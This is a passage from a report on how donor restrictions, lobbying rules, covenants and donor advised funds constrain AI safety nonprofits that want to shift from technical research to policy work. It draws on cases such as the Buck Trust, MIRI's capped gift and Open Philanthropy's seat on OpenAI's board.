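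The best-known attempt to lift a restriction on grounds of efficiency failed. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil stock for the needy, and for other charitable purposes, in Marin County, a rich county north of San Francisco. The tax authorities accepted a value of about $11.7 million, but Shell bought the stock in 1979 for $253 million. *The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987) recounts how the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, went to court in January 1984 to spend some of it in neighboring counties. The foundation argued that giving in Marin was inefficient compared with the alternatives, without claiming that Marin had run out of needs. The judge refused to hear evidence about needs in other counties. After nearly six months of trial the foundation gave up and resigned its role, and in August 1986 the court rejected the change. The trust paid all the lawyers' fees, which came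 to over $12 million.

The foundation harmed itself further by trying to show that its own grants in Marin had been inefficient. Its staff had to criticize work they had praised for years, and the charities they criticized joined the fight against it. A laboratory arguing that a restriction had become impracticable would similarly have to tell a court that its own research was failing. Its other funders could read the public filing, and its researchers might look for other jobs.

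The Buck case is an imperfect guide to current law. The foundation never appealed, so no higher court considered its theory, and "wasteful" became a standard ground for cy pres only later. Gary's example of a wasteful restriction is an endowment that has grown far beyond what its program needs, roughly as Buck's stock did. This ground would be little help to the laboratory, because $1.5 million is clearly not too much for interpretability research.

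Even if the laboratory won, the judge might not approve the use it wanted, because the new use has to be consistent with the purposes in the gift document. NCCUSL's comments suggest that a school that closes its nursing program could use an old nursing scholarship fund for other scholarships, but not for a football stadium. By the same reasoning, a judge might approve other technical safety research and refuse a policy program. The judge could also order the laboratory to pay the money to a group that still works on interpretability.

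Procedure varies by state. In *Attorney General Guidelines on Notice Requirements of G.L. c. 180, §8A(c)*, the Massachusetts Attorney General asks a charity to submit a draft complaint for review and to file it in court only after the attorney general assents. The review gives the charity an early indication of whether it will face opposition.

UPMIFA also has a shortcut for funds worth less than $25,000 and more than 20 years old. The charity can apply cy pres principles itself, 60 days after notifying the attorney general. Some states have raised the ceiling, and Ohio's is $250,000. The laboratory's fund is 60 times the model limit and 18 years short of the required age. Few AI safety organizations have existed for 20 years, so the shortcut is almost useless to the field.

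### Returning the money or finishing the work

The laboratory can also give the money back. This is simple if the grant agreement requires the laboratory to return unspent funds when it stops the project, as many foundations' agreements do. Without such a clause, the laboratory would need legal advice before sending the money anywhere. A donor who claimed a tax deduction for a completed gift usually can't just take it back. Some donors specify that a gift will go to another charity or return to their heirs if the recipient breaks its terms, but Gary reports that such clauses are uncommon.

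A foundation that likes the new plan can take back the old grant and make another one, sometimes within weeks, so returning the money doesn't have to end the relationship. The danger is that the laboratory gives up $1.5 million before it knows whether it will get the new grant.

The laboratory could also do the interpretability research it promised. Five researchers costing $150,000 a year each would use up the money in two years. If it already pays some interpretability researchers from unrestricted funds, and the grant agreement covers their work, it can charge their salaries to the restricted grant and spend the unrestricted money on policy. Some policy work may also fit the restriction. A paper on whether regulators could rely on interpretability tools to inspect a model is arguably interpretability research, but a campaign for a licensing bill isn't.

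### Money the organization already holds when it changes its purposes

Even unrestricted money can be a problem if the policy work falls outside the purposes clause in the laboratory's founding documents. The mission statement on the laboratory's website is separate from this clause and, as Lawyers Alliance's *Changing the Purposes Clause of a New York Not-for-Profit Corporation* (2021) points out, isn't legally binding. If the clause covers "scientific and educational purposes", policy research probably fits already. If it covers only "research in machine learning", the board will have to amend it, and lawyers disagree about whether the laboratory may then spend its existing reserves on policy.

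Gary cites the law professor Robert Katz, who argues that boards should be free to spend money given without conditions on a charity's new purposes, because they will generally put it to better use than rules fixed in the past would allow. Gary also presents the opposing view, that people who gave without conditions still gave to the charity as it was. The Massachusetts attorney general once argued that people who support a home for abandoned animals don't expect its board to take up vivisection.

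That remark comes from a dispute over a Boston hospital that planned to sell its building and become a grantmaker. In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that state law allowed the hospital to amend its purposes, and declined to limit the amendment to the hospital's "dominant charitable purpose". But as Gary reads the decision, the hospital couldn't spend donations received before the amendment on the new purposes, even if they were given without restrictions.

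Several other states protect earlier gifts in similar ways. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp* (1985), New York's highest court held that a charity can't use an amendment to redirect money from the purposes for which donors gave it unless it meets a standard similar to cy pres. When a New York charity adds a purpose, an officer now has to swear that the charity will keep its present assets for its existing purposes and use only future assets for the new one. Minnesota restricts a charity's assets to the purposes for which it received them, regardless of later amendments.

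A donor who gave to make AI safe would have less reason to object to policy work than the animal home's donors would have to object to vivisection. Still, the laboratory needs its unrestricted reserves to pay for the change, so it should settle whether it can spend them on policy work before its leaders count on them. It could easily have adopted a broad purposes clause at its founding.

### Why policy work raises the lobbying rules

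While the laboratory did only technical research, its foundation had little reason to think about lobbying. Many foundations are private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company and mainly make grants. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes them on five kinds of spending, listed in the IRS's *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations*: attempts to influence legislation, election activity, certain grants to individuals, grants to organizations that aren't public charities unless the foundation supervises them closely, and spending for noncharitable purposes. The tax on the foundation starts at 20% of the amount spent. Public charities, which include most research nonprofits, may lobby within limits, so the rules have to distinguish a foundation's support for a charity from support for its lobbying.

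Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, either directly or by urging the public to contact legislators, so much policy work doesn't count. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), nonpartisan analysis can take a position without being lobbying if it gives readers enough of the facts to reach their own conclusion. Talking to a regulatory agency about its rules generally isn't lobbying either. The laboratory could publish a report that recommends audits of frontier models without lobbying, but asking a senator to vote for a bill that requires them would be lobbying.

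General support grants restrict a grantee the least. A foundation that makes one to a public charity owes no tax even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*. The foundation must not earmark the grant for lobbying, meaning the two can't agree, orally or in writing, to use it that way.

When a foundation funds a specific project, it must also give no more than the project has budgeted for work other than lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a project costs $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation can safely give as much as $180,000. If it gives $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000.

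The regulation also covers grantees that change their plans during a project. Suppose a charity tells a foundation that its three-year project will cost $100,000 a year, half of it for lobbying, and the foundation agrees to give $40,000 a year. In the first year the charity spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation owes no tax on its first payment, because it reasonably relied on the budget. But if it makes the second payment knowing this, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of that payment is taxable. A foundation may therefore have to withhold money from a grantee that shifts its spending to lobbying, even if it agrees with the grantee's politics.

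The form of a release therefore matters to the laboratory. If the foundation converts the $1.5 million to general support, the laboratory can use it for policy work, including some lobbying. The foundation could instead take the money back and make a new grant of $750,000 a year for a policy project. If that project costs $900,000 a year, including $200,000 for lobbying, the foundation can safely fund only $700,000 a year. The two sides would then have to cut the grant by $50,000 a year or change the budget.

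Some grant agreements ban lobbying altogether. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) calls such a ban "unnecessarily restrictive" in a grant to a public charity, and an IRS letter confirms that a foundation needs one only when the money will go to an organization that isn't a public charity. If the original interpretability grant contains a ban, the laboratory should ask the foundation to remove it in the same letter that lifts the purpose restriction. Otherwise the laboratory may have money for policy work but be unable to pay anyone to meet legislators about a bill.

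Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) explains that a private foundation can't make a general support grant to a group that operates as a project inside a larger charity. Even if the group can spend the money on anything it likes, the foundation has to treat the grant as a project grant and check the group's lobbying budget.

The laboratory also has its own limit on lobbying. A public charity can choose a formula that allows it to spend on lobbying up to 20% of its first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million. With a budget of $3 million, the laboratory could spend $300,000 a year on lobbying, including at most $75,000 on appeals to the public. That would pay for a small team in Washington, but a group that wanted to spend most of its money on passing bills would need a different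 legal form.

### English charities

Several organizations in this field are charities in England and Wales, where the regulator, the Charity Commission, can change a restricted purpose without a court case. The grounds for a change are also wider, and include the purpose no longer being a "suitable and effective" way to use the money. Dale called Parliament's 1960 reform of cy pres quite dramatic and wondered whether it had reduced giving, but knew of no data. English law is stricter about unrestricted money, because cy pres covers all of a charitable company's assets, even those given without a restriction. English charities may campaign for changes in the law to serve their purposes, but can't have a political purpose. If a charity receives money from a US private foundation, section 4945 may also apply, and the foundation may then have to supervise the grant closely and ban lobbying with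 it.

### What the laboratory should do

The table compares the laboratory's options. The times and costs are rough estimates for a charity with a competent lawyer and a $1.5 million fund.

| Option | Time | Legal cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation consents in writing | 2 to 8 weeks | Under $5,000 | Money free for policy, if the foundation agrees |
| Deviation | 4 to 12 months | $30,000 to $100,000 | Probably refused, since the restriction concerns purpose |
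| Cy pres, attorney general assents | 6 to 12 months | $50,000 to $150,000 | At best, other technical research |
| Cy pres, opponents contest it | 2 years or more | $500,000 or more | Probably refused |
| Small, old fund | Not available | None | None |
| Return the money | 2 to 6 weeks | Under $5,000 | Loses $1.5 million unless the foundation makes a new grant |
| Finish the research | About 2 years | None | Meets the terms but delays part of the change |

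The court options look poor for the laboratory, even before considering its odds of winning. It would probably pay its lawyers from unrestricted funds, which it could otherwise spend on policy, and a judge might still refuse to change the restriction. Court makes more sense for a university that holds a dead donor's fund for a department that no longer exists.

The laboratory should write to the foundation before it dismantles its research team, and keep spending the grant only on interpretability until the foundation answers. If it pays policy staff from the grant without permission, the attorney general can intervene, and in some cases the donor can sue. How much the foundation will agree to depends on bargaining and on how long the laboratory can wait. The foundation's release of the restriction can be a single page. It should state the amount, convert it to general support, remove any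 ban on lobbying, and be signed by someone with authority to change the grant. It shouldn't mention any bill that the foundation hopes the laboratory will support, because that could turn the grant into money earmarked for lobbying.

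## What other conditions do donors attach, and which of them block a change of plan?

Even if the foundation in the laboratory's case signs a release and converts the $1.5 million to general support, the laboratory may be unable to change its plan. The grant agreement may also require a particular scientist to lead the work, hold back half the money until the laboratory reaches a milestone, or give the foundation a seat on the board. A letter that lifts only the purpose restriction leaves those terms in force.

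Donor covenants resemble the covenants in loans. A bank that lends to a company usually requires it to meet conditions, such as keeping its debt below three times its annual earnings or asking before selling a division. If the company breaks a condition, the bank can normally demand early repayment. Banks often waive the breach instead, perhaps for a fee or a higher interest rate, because pushing a working company into default could cost them more. So the covenant mainly makes the borrower renegotiate with the bank when circumstances change. Donors use their terms similarly, and Yermack calls the practice of limiting managers through gift restrictions "donor governance".

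A donor loses less than a bank by granting a waiver, because the donor never expected to get the money back. But a company can pay its bank for a waiver, while a charity has little to offer a donor who dislikes the new plan. Loan covenants end when the borrower repays, but a donor's terms can last much longer. Dale (2017) looks for a middle ground between following donors' restrictions too strictly and too loosely, and cites John Eason's warning that attempts to control a gift forever will often come to conflict with its charitable aims.

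A condition can restrict what the money can be used for, when it arrives or can be spent, or who controls the organization's decisions. The wording doesn't always show which of these it will affect most.

### Payment over time

A donor who promises several million dollars can pay it in installments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a general support grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. Installments like these control only when the grantee is paid. If the donor has firmly promised them, the grantee can change its plan in the second year and still collect the third payment.

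Donors also have some control when they pay in installments that they are free to stop. In the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during discussions about OpenAI's future (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Savitt also said that Musk used promises of funding to bully the founders. This was one side's opening statement, so it's weak evidence about Musk's motives. But an organization that loses $20 million a year during an argument about strategy will feel pressure whatever the donor intended.

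### MIRI's capped gift of 2021

In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, a token whose holders vote on how to run a lending project called MakerDAO. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, it sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024, or $10 million in total. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

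MIRI's announcement mentions only this time restriction. Its audited accounts are better evidence that the donor didn't limit how MIRI could use the money, because they list restricted funds by type. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) lists $8,585,297 as "time restricted" at the end of that year, with separate lines for AI Impacts, a research project ($416,870), and AI safety retraining ($5,400). A gift restricted to alignment research would also have needed its own line.

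The table compares the announced schedule with the balances in the accounts and MIRI's spending. The figures for the last two years come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*.

| Year | Newly spendable | Left at year-end, by the schedule | Time-restricted balance in the accounts | Research spending | Outreach spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
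| 2022 | $2.5M | $10,592,829 | $11,085,297 | | |
| 2023 | $2.5M | $8,092,829 | $8,585,297 | $5.10M | $0.95M |
| 2024 | $2.5M | $5,592,829 | $6,085,297 | $3.25M | $1.76M |
| 2025 | $5.59M | $0 | $0 | $1.76M | $3.80M |

In each of the first three years, the balance in the accounts is $492,468 higher than the schedule implies. The accounts don't explain the gap, but a smaller gift that also became available in 2025 would be consistent with it.

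The gift's cap of $2.5 million a year probably didn't slow MIRI's strategy shift. At the end of 2023 MIRI had $10.8 million in financial assets free of donor restrictions, and another $2.5 million of the gift became available in 2024. It could therefore have spent about $13.3 million that year, and it spent $6.5 million. The cap would have mattered if MIRI had wanted to buy a national advertising campaign at once. It would also have constrained an organization with no other savings, which would have had to run on $2.5 million a year while holding several times as much.

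The capped money also lengthened MIRI's runway. At its 2024 rate of spending, the $10.8 million would have lasted about 20 months, and the time-restricted balance added roughly 16 more. This is easy to miss in the accounts because the 2024 report deducts all restricted money from the assets available within a year, including the part of the gift that became available in 2025. On that basis MIRI had about 16 months of runway at the end of 2024, but it actually had about 27.

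MIRI didn't give the donor's reasons for the cap. The cap did give the donor good assurance that the gift would still be supporting MIRI in its fifth year, because the leaders couldn't spend it all on hiring in the first. MIRI gained certainty too, because it had sold the tokens and a later fall in their price couldn't shrink the gift. In 2024 and 2025, it also recorded all its investment income as unrestricted.

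A donor paying $2.5 million a year could have stopped when MIRI turned to policy in 2023. This donor had given up that influence by handing over all the money beforehand, so the change of strategy did not affect MIRI's right to the money.

### Milestones, matching and unearned money

MIRI owned the 2021 gift from the start and only had to wait to spend it. A grantee with a milestone grant or a matching pledge may never become entitled to the money. US accounting rules separate the two cases with a test that the Financial Accounting Standards Board revised in 2018. As the accounting firm KPMG summarizes it, a contribution is conditional if the agreement contains both of these:

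- a barrier that the recipient must overcome before it is entitled to the money
- a right for the donor to take the money back, or to be released from paying it

SingerLewak, another accounting firm, lists three indicators of a barrier: a measurable target, little discretion for the recipient over how to do the work, and a requirement related to the purpose of the grant. A duty to send an annual report is usually too administrative to count. The table applies the test to terms the laboratory might find in a grant letter.

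| Term in the letter | Barrier | Right of return or release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$600,000 for interpretability research" | No | No | Restricted, unconditional |
| "$600,000 for interpretability research. Please return anything unspent" | No | Yes | Restricted, unconditional |
| "$600,000 once you publish 200 test problems. Otherwise we owe nothing" | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| "$600,000 to match other gifts received by June. Any unmatched amount lapses" | Yes | Yes | Conditional |

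James Moore & Co.'s *Conditional Contributions?* explains that a restriction doesn't affect whether a charity is entitled to a contribution, so the laboratory can record the money in the first two rows as income immediately. It can't do this with the money in the other two rows, even if the donor pays early. According to GBQ, a charity has to record conditional money paid in advance as a liability, much like a loan, until it has substantially met the conditions.

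For that reason, unearned money doesn't count as runway. Suppose the laboratory spends $150,000 a month and has $1.5 million in the bank, including a $600,000 advance on the test problems. Only $900,000 of that belongs to the laboratory, so it has six months of runway rather than ten. If its leaders drop the test problems for policy work, they will probably have to return the advance. It would also be misleading to multiply $600,000 by a 70% chance of success and add $420,000 to the runway, because the laboratory will end up with either four extra months or none, and it has to be able to survive both outcomes.

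How much a milestone hinders a change of plan depends on what the grantee has to achieve. The conditional $52 million in Resolution's grant, for instance, commits Resolution to a certain scale more than to a particular theory. A milestone that requires a working interpretability tool commits a laboratory to that line of research, because the laboratory can earn the money only by continuing. If the donor instead paid for a published test of whether the method works, the laboratory would earn the money even if the method failed, and would have less reason to delay bad news.

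Matching pledges restrict timing and needn't limit how the grantee uses the money, but they increase the loss if other donors stop giving. Under a one-for-one match, a strategy shift that drives away $300,000 in gifts can cost the organization $600,000. The match may therefore favor a plan that donors already understand, even though the pledge's terms don't mention strategy.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

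In 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit with other substantial funders, approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead recommended $30 million in general support, paid equally over three years. Under this proposal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

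Open Philanthropy sought a part in OpenAI's decisions instead of restricting its grant to safety research, partly because it found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead. It thought that working closely with OpenAI would prepare it for more possible futures than funding any one line of research. It also expected disagreements. When OpenAI launched, it had stressed distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought it might turn out to be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but it wouldn't have been surprised by new ones.

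Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to be the grant's main benefit, ahead of the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end. In deciding whether to renew, it would mainly ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing AI risk and whether the partnership was helping it become one.

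Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project. This is a fair point about what the grantee gained. It also suggests that Open Philanthropy couldn't put much pressure on OpenAI by threatening not to renew, because withdrawing money alone has less effect on a grantee that values the endorsement more.

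The seat gave Karnofsky one vote on a board that, when OpenAI announced it in early 2018, had four members: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 listed eight directors, so Karnofsky's share of the votes had halved although he kept his seat. Like any director, he was also bound to act for OpenAI and its mission, not for the funder that had placed him there. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, while he was on the board.

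It's hard to tell what Karnofsky changed. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied the money, wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that influence on a board is hard to establish and that there might be legal limits on what anyone could share. He also thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner. Moskovitz had an obvious interest in thinking well of the grant, but nobody outside the boardroom has much evidence against his account.

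Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the idea had been to have a seat for a few years and help with governance at a crucial early time. By that measure the grant succeeded, since he stayed about a year and a half beyond the three-year term. He resigned in the fall of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 that the two were engaged and that Karnofsky shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher, connections that had made the partnership easy to form.

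Open Philanthropy's account of the grant doesn't mention a right to name a successor. Helen Toner, who had worked there, joined the board in September 2021, but OpenAI (2021) introduced her as director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center and didn't mention a funder's seat. She later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Even a director can learn of a decision too late to influence it if the executives don't share their plans.

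A board seat gives a donor a share of control over the organization, but an ordinary seat doesn't let the donor block a change of strategy. Open Philanthropy's seat let it argue its case from inside for several years. To do more, it would have needed written terms giving it a veto over named decisions, a right to information and a right to replace the director who held its seat. A grantee should treat any of those terms as far more serious than the seat itself.

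### Reporting and publication duties

Reporting requirements do little to restrict a change of plan, because they inform the funder without letting it decide. They can even make a change easier, since a funder who has read two years of disappointing results is less likely to be shocked when the grantee asks to stop. Reports become an obstacle when they measure only progress on the old plan. If the laboratory has to report the number of interpretability papers it publishes, a year of good policy work will look like a failure.

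A duty to publish can be much more restrictive. Musk claimed that OpenAI had promised him to keep its work open source, but Savitt told the jury that there was no record of such a promise. Open Philanthropy had raised the possibility in 2017 that some breakthroughs might be too dangerous to release, and such a promise could have stopped OpenAI from withholding them. AI safety groups may also find that some of their own results are too dangerous to publish. A donor who wants openness can allow for this by requiring publication unless the organization's leaders judge that it would be unsafe.

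### Named staff

Some donors are backing a particular researcher. MIRI's accounts for 2025 show $192,911 restricted to the Eisenstat Research Program, named after the researcher Sam Eisenstat. The restriction works much like a promise to keep that program going. The fund is under 2% of MIRI's net assets, so it hardly limits the organization. But it gives Eisenstat some protection from cuts to MIRI's overall research spending, which fell by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2025.

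A term that names the head of the whole organization is more dangerous. If the grant ends when the research director leaves, and she leaves because she opposes the turn to policy, the organization loses both her and the money. Donors may also ask later for a say in hiring. Lee Bass gave Yale $20 million for a program in Western civilization, then wanted to approve the professors who would teach it. Yale refused and returned the money in 1995.

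### Limits on advocacy

A limit on advocacy restricts what a grant can be used for. A group that stays in technical research may never notice it, but for a group moving into policy it can be the most important sentence in the agreement. The wording matters because some limits cover more than lobbying as US tax law defines it. In 2016 the UK government announced a clause that would have barred grant recipients from using the money to try to influence legislation or regulation. Many scientists and charities objected, and the government paused the clause before it took effect and later replaced it. Under a similar clause, a laboratory could publish a study of AI audits but might need other money to send it to a regulator with recommendations.

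### Repayment clauses

A repayment clause adds a penalty for breaking a grant's other terms. US tax rules require such a clause when a private foundation funds an organization that isn't a public charity, unless an exception applies. The grantee must promise to repay any money it doesn't use for the grant's purposes and to report every year.

If the laboratory has to return unspent funds, it loses only money it hasn't used. BDO's *FASB Clarifies Not-for-Profit Grant and Contributions Accounting* lists a penalty limited to the unspent amount among the signs that a payment is a contribution and not a purchase. Repaying misspent funds is worse because the money is already gone. If the laboratory had spent $400,000 of a restricted grant on policy salaries before asking the donor, it would have to repay that amount from its unrestricted reserves.

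### Ranking the conditions

The table ranks the conditions by how much they would hinder a technical research group that wants to move into policy. The ranking is a judgment and would differ for other changes of plan. A group switching from one kind of technical research to another could ignore the first row, and for a group that had decided to keep its results secret, the duty to publish would rank first.

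| Rank | Condition | What it binds | Effect on a move into policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit on advocacy | Purpose | Blocks much of the new work until the donor waives it |
| 2 | Repayment of misspent money | Purpose | Turns spending on the new plan into a debt |
| 3 | Milestone from the old plan | Purpose and timing | Forfeits the money not yet earned |
| 4 | Named staff | Purpose and control | Blocks the change if the person leaves or refuses |
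| 5 | Installments the donor can stop | Timing, and control in practice | Lets the donor reconsider at each payment |
| 6 | Matching pledge | Timing | Doubles the cost of losing other donors |
| 7 | Duty to publish | Purpose | Usually little |
| 8 | Board seat without a veto | Control | Gives the funder a voice and one vote |
| 9 | Yearly cap on spending | Timing | Matters only if the new plan costs more than the cap and other savings allow |
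| 10 | Regular reports | Control | Takes staff time and may speed up consent |

A covenant that requires the donor's approval for any change of strategy would be a greater obstacle to a change of plan than any of these conditions. It can be short enough to overlook, such as "the grantee will not materially alter its program without our prior written agreement". In a general support grant, that sentence removes much of the freedom that the term "general support" implies.

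## What changes when the money comes through a donor advised fund?

A clause that makes a grantee ask before changing its program depends on the donor being able to sign an agreement about the money. Someone who gives through a donor advised fund (DAF) can't do that, because the sponsoring organization already owns the money when the grant goes out. The laboratory therefore has to deal with both the sponsor, which probably has no opinion about interpretability, and the donor, who is now only an adviser and may care a great deal about it but has almost no legal power over the grant.

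### How the money moves

Take the engineer who puts $200,000 of shares into a DAF and later supports an alignment group.

1. She gives the shares to the sponsoring organization and can deduct the gift from her taxable income that year. To get the deduction, she needs a written statement from the sponsor that it has exclusive legal control of what she gave.
2. The sponsor usually sells the shares, invests the proceeds and charges fees to the account.
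3. Months or years later, she recommends a grant. She gets no second deduction for it.
4. The sponsor checks that the recipient is eligible, then sends the money or declines.

Section 4966 of the Internal Revenue Code (*Donor Advised Funds*, 2023) defines a donor advised fund as an account that the sponsor identifies with a particular donor's contributions, that the sponsor owns and controls, and for which the donor has, or reasonably expects to have, the privilege of advising on grants or investments. Congress added this section in the Pension Protection Act of 2006, according to a 2023 Federal Register notice that proposed detailed rules. Those rules were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*.

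Section 4966 also taxes the sponsor 20% of any improper grant. A grant to an individual is always improper, so if the engineer's sponsor sent $200,000 to an independent researcher, it would owe $40,000. A manager who knowingly approved the payment could owe another $10,000. Independent researchers therefore need a host charity to receive DAF money. The sponsor can fund a group that isn't a public charity only if the money is for charitable purposes and the sponsor supervises the spending, so the group may need the sponsor's approval to change its plan.

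This tax does not apply to grants to most public charities. If the laboratory is one of these, the fund's sponsor has little tax reason to care whether the laboratory studies neural networks or writes policy papers.

### What the donor keeps

Philip Pinkert opened a donor advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007 and later sued, arguing that Schwab Charitable had breached its duties by paying too much for its affiliate's services and choosing poor investments, which left less for him to direct to charities. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the claim in federal court.

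Pinkert mainly argued that he had kept a property right to decide where the money went. The court rejected this argument based on the policies he had accepted when he gave. They made contributions "irrevocable and unconditional" and prohibited donors from reserving any right to direct grants. They also let Schwab Charitable decline or modify a recommendation "for any other reason". Pinkert had kept only the right to give nonbinding advice, and he admitted that Schwab Charitable had followed his advice in the past.

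Pinkert also argued that smaller grants would do less for his reputation and express his values less strongly, and that he might have to put in more money to make up the difference. The court dismissed these claims because he hadn't described any planned grant that the fees would prevent. Judge Daniel Bress would have ruled out claims about reputation and expression altogether, because Pinkert had given up the money.

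Pinkert never claimed that the sponsor had refused to listen to him, so the court didn't decide what would happen if a sponsor did. It also left open whether he could sue under California law. His complaint was about the sponsor's fees, so he was in a different position from a donor who objects to what a grantee did with the money. In 2026 the judge in *Musk v. Altman* held that giving through DAFs had not ended Musk's standing to sue OpenAI.

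In practice, advisers have far more influence than these documents suggest. Musk used DAFs at Vanguard and Fidelity, and neither side in his lawsuit could point to a time when either sponsor had failed to send OpenAI money he recommended. That is one very rich donor's experience, but a sponsor that often refused reasonable requests would soon lose customers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority over the money and the adviser has most of the real authority.

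### Who can agree to a release

The purpose of a DAF grant normally appears in the letter that the sponsor sends with the payment. Sponsors generally let an adviser leave the purpose as general support or enter a narrower one, which the letter then repeats. The letter also typically tells the charity not to give the adviser anything valuable in return. Suppose the laboratory wants to spend a $200,000 grant on policy:

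- If the letter says "general support", the laboratory can go ahead.
- If it says "for interpretability research", the laboratory needs a release.
- If it says "general support" but the engineer sent her own email hoping the money would pay for interpretability, the laboratory can probably go ahead. The sponsor made the grant, and the sponsor's letter contains its terms. But the judge in *Musk v. Altman* let Musk try to prove that he had attached terms to money that reached OpenAI through DAFs, so the laboratory would be wise to talk to the engineer first.

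If a release is needed, the sponsor should sign it. The model law on charitable funds lets a donor consent to a change, and the legal donor of this grant is the charity that owned the money. An email from the engineer saying "of course, use it for policy" shows goodwill but isn't the sponsor's consent. The laboratory should get her support, ask her to tell the sponsor, and then get the sponsor's consent in writing. The sponsor could legally consent without consulting her, but the laboratory would be foolish to rely on that if it hopes for another grant.

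If an individual donor has died, a laboratory that wants to change how it uses a restricted gift may have to go to court. With a grant from a donor advised fund, the legal donor is the fund's sponsor, an institution that still exists after the person advising the fund dies and can approve the change in a letter.

The sponsor's role also makes it harder to attach donor covenants. The engineer can't make the sponsor hold back money until the laboratory publishes a test, and the sponsor is unlikely to want a seat on the laboratory's board. She can't use the account to buy herself a benefit either. If she recommended the grant and the laboratory paid her $20,000 in return, she would owe a tax of 125% of the benefit, or $25,000, under section 4967. A manager at the sponsor who agreed to the grant knowing about the payment would owe $2,000.

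The donor can still make informal demands. She might agree to recommend a $50,000 grant every quarter for as long as she likes the laboratory's plan.

### Promises of future grants

An adviser can't bind the sponsor to a future grant. If the engineer writes that she intends to recommend $200,000 a year for three years, the laboratory has a useful indication of her plans but no right to the money. It shouldn't count the second and third years as income or runway.

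She could instead sign a personal pledge, which the laboratory may be able to enforce against her, depending on state law. Paying the pledge from the DAF raises a tax problem, because she would benefit from using charitable money to settle her own debt. In a 2017 notice, the IRS said it would not treat this as a prohibited benefit if the sponsor did not mention the pledge, she received nothing else of value, and she claimed no deduction for the grant. If she changed her mind after the laboratory moved into policy, the pledge could still bind her, though not the account, and she might have to pay from her own pocket.

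A donor can also set up a fund that pays only one named organization. Section 4966 doesn't treat such a fund as a DAF, and under the proposed rules it can't pay third parties on the organization's behalf. A fund like this would protect the laboratory better than a promise, because the engineer couldn't redirect the money to a rival if she disliked a new strategy. Few donors are likely to give up that control.

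### How quickly the money leaves

US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets each year, but it sets no annual minimum for donor advised funds (DAFs). The National Philanthropic Trust's annual *Donor-Advised Fund Report*, the standard source for DAF figures, adds up sponsors' tax filings. It found that DAFs granted $54.8 billion in 2023, about 24% of their assets at the end of 2022.

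That is much faster than the foundation minimum, but a sector-wide average is a poor guide to any one account. If four accounts hold $1 million each, and one pays out $960,000 while the others pay out nothing, the payout rate is also 24%. Some of the total may also be transfers from one DAF to another, which the law permits without tax. To help predict an adviser's next grant, the laboratory should ask how much she has recommended in the past two years.

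It is harder to say how often DAF grants are unrestricted. On Form 990, the annual return for US charities, sponsors report the number of accounts, total contributions, total grants and the balance, without separating general support from project grants. The process makes general support easy to choose, but that isn't evidence of how often donors choose it.

A donor who has already taken the deduction and can't get the money back gains nothing for herself by keeping it in the account, so she bargains differently from one deciding whether to give at all. The laboratory is competing with other charities and with her option of waiting another year.

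### Anthropic's shares

Much of the new money around AI may reach nonprofits through donor advised funds (DAFs). Pollard reports that Anthropic has 5,300 employees and that its DAF providers include Daffy. About half the staff take part in the company's matching program. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches each share pledged by longer-serving employees with three shares, and each share pledged by newer employees with one.

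Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that, at a share price of $95, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and the match would add about $53 billion. If half the current staff made all the pledges, the average participant would have pledged nearly $9 million, or almost $29 million with the match. The pledges are surely spread very unevenly, but many participants could still give as much as a small foundation.

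The table converts the main commitments to the closing price on November 23, 2026, of $87.64.

| Commitment | Approximate value | When the money could move | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
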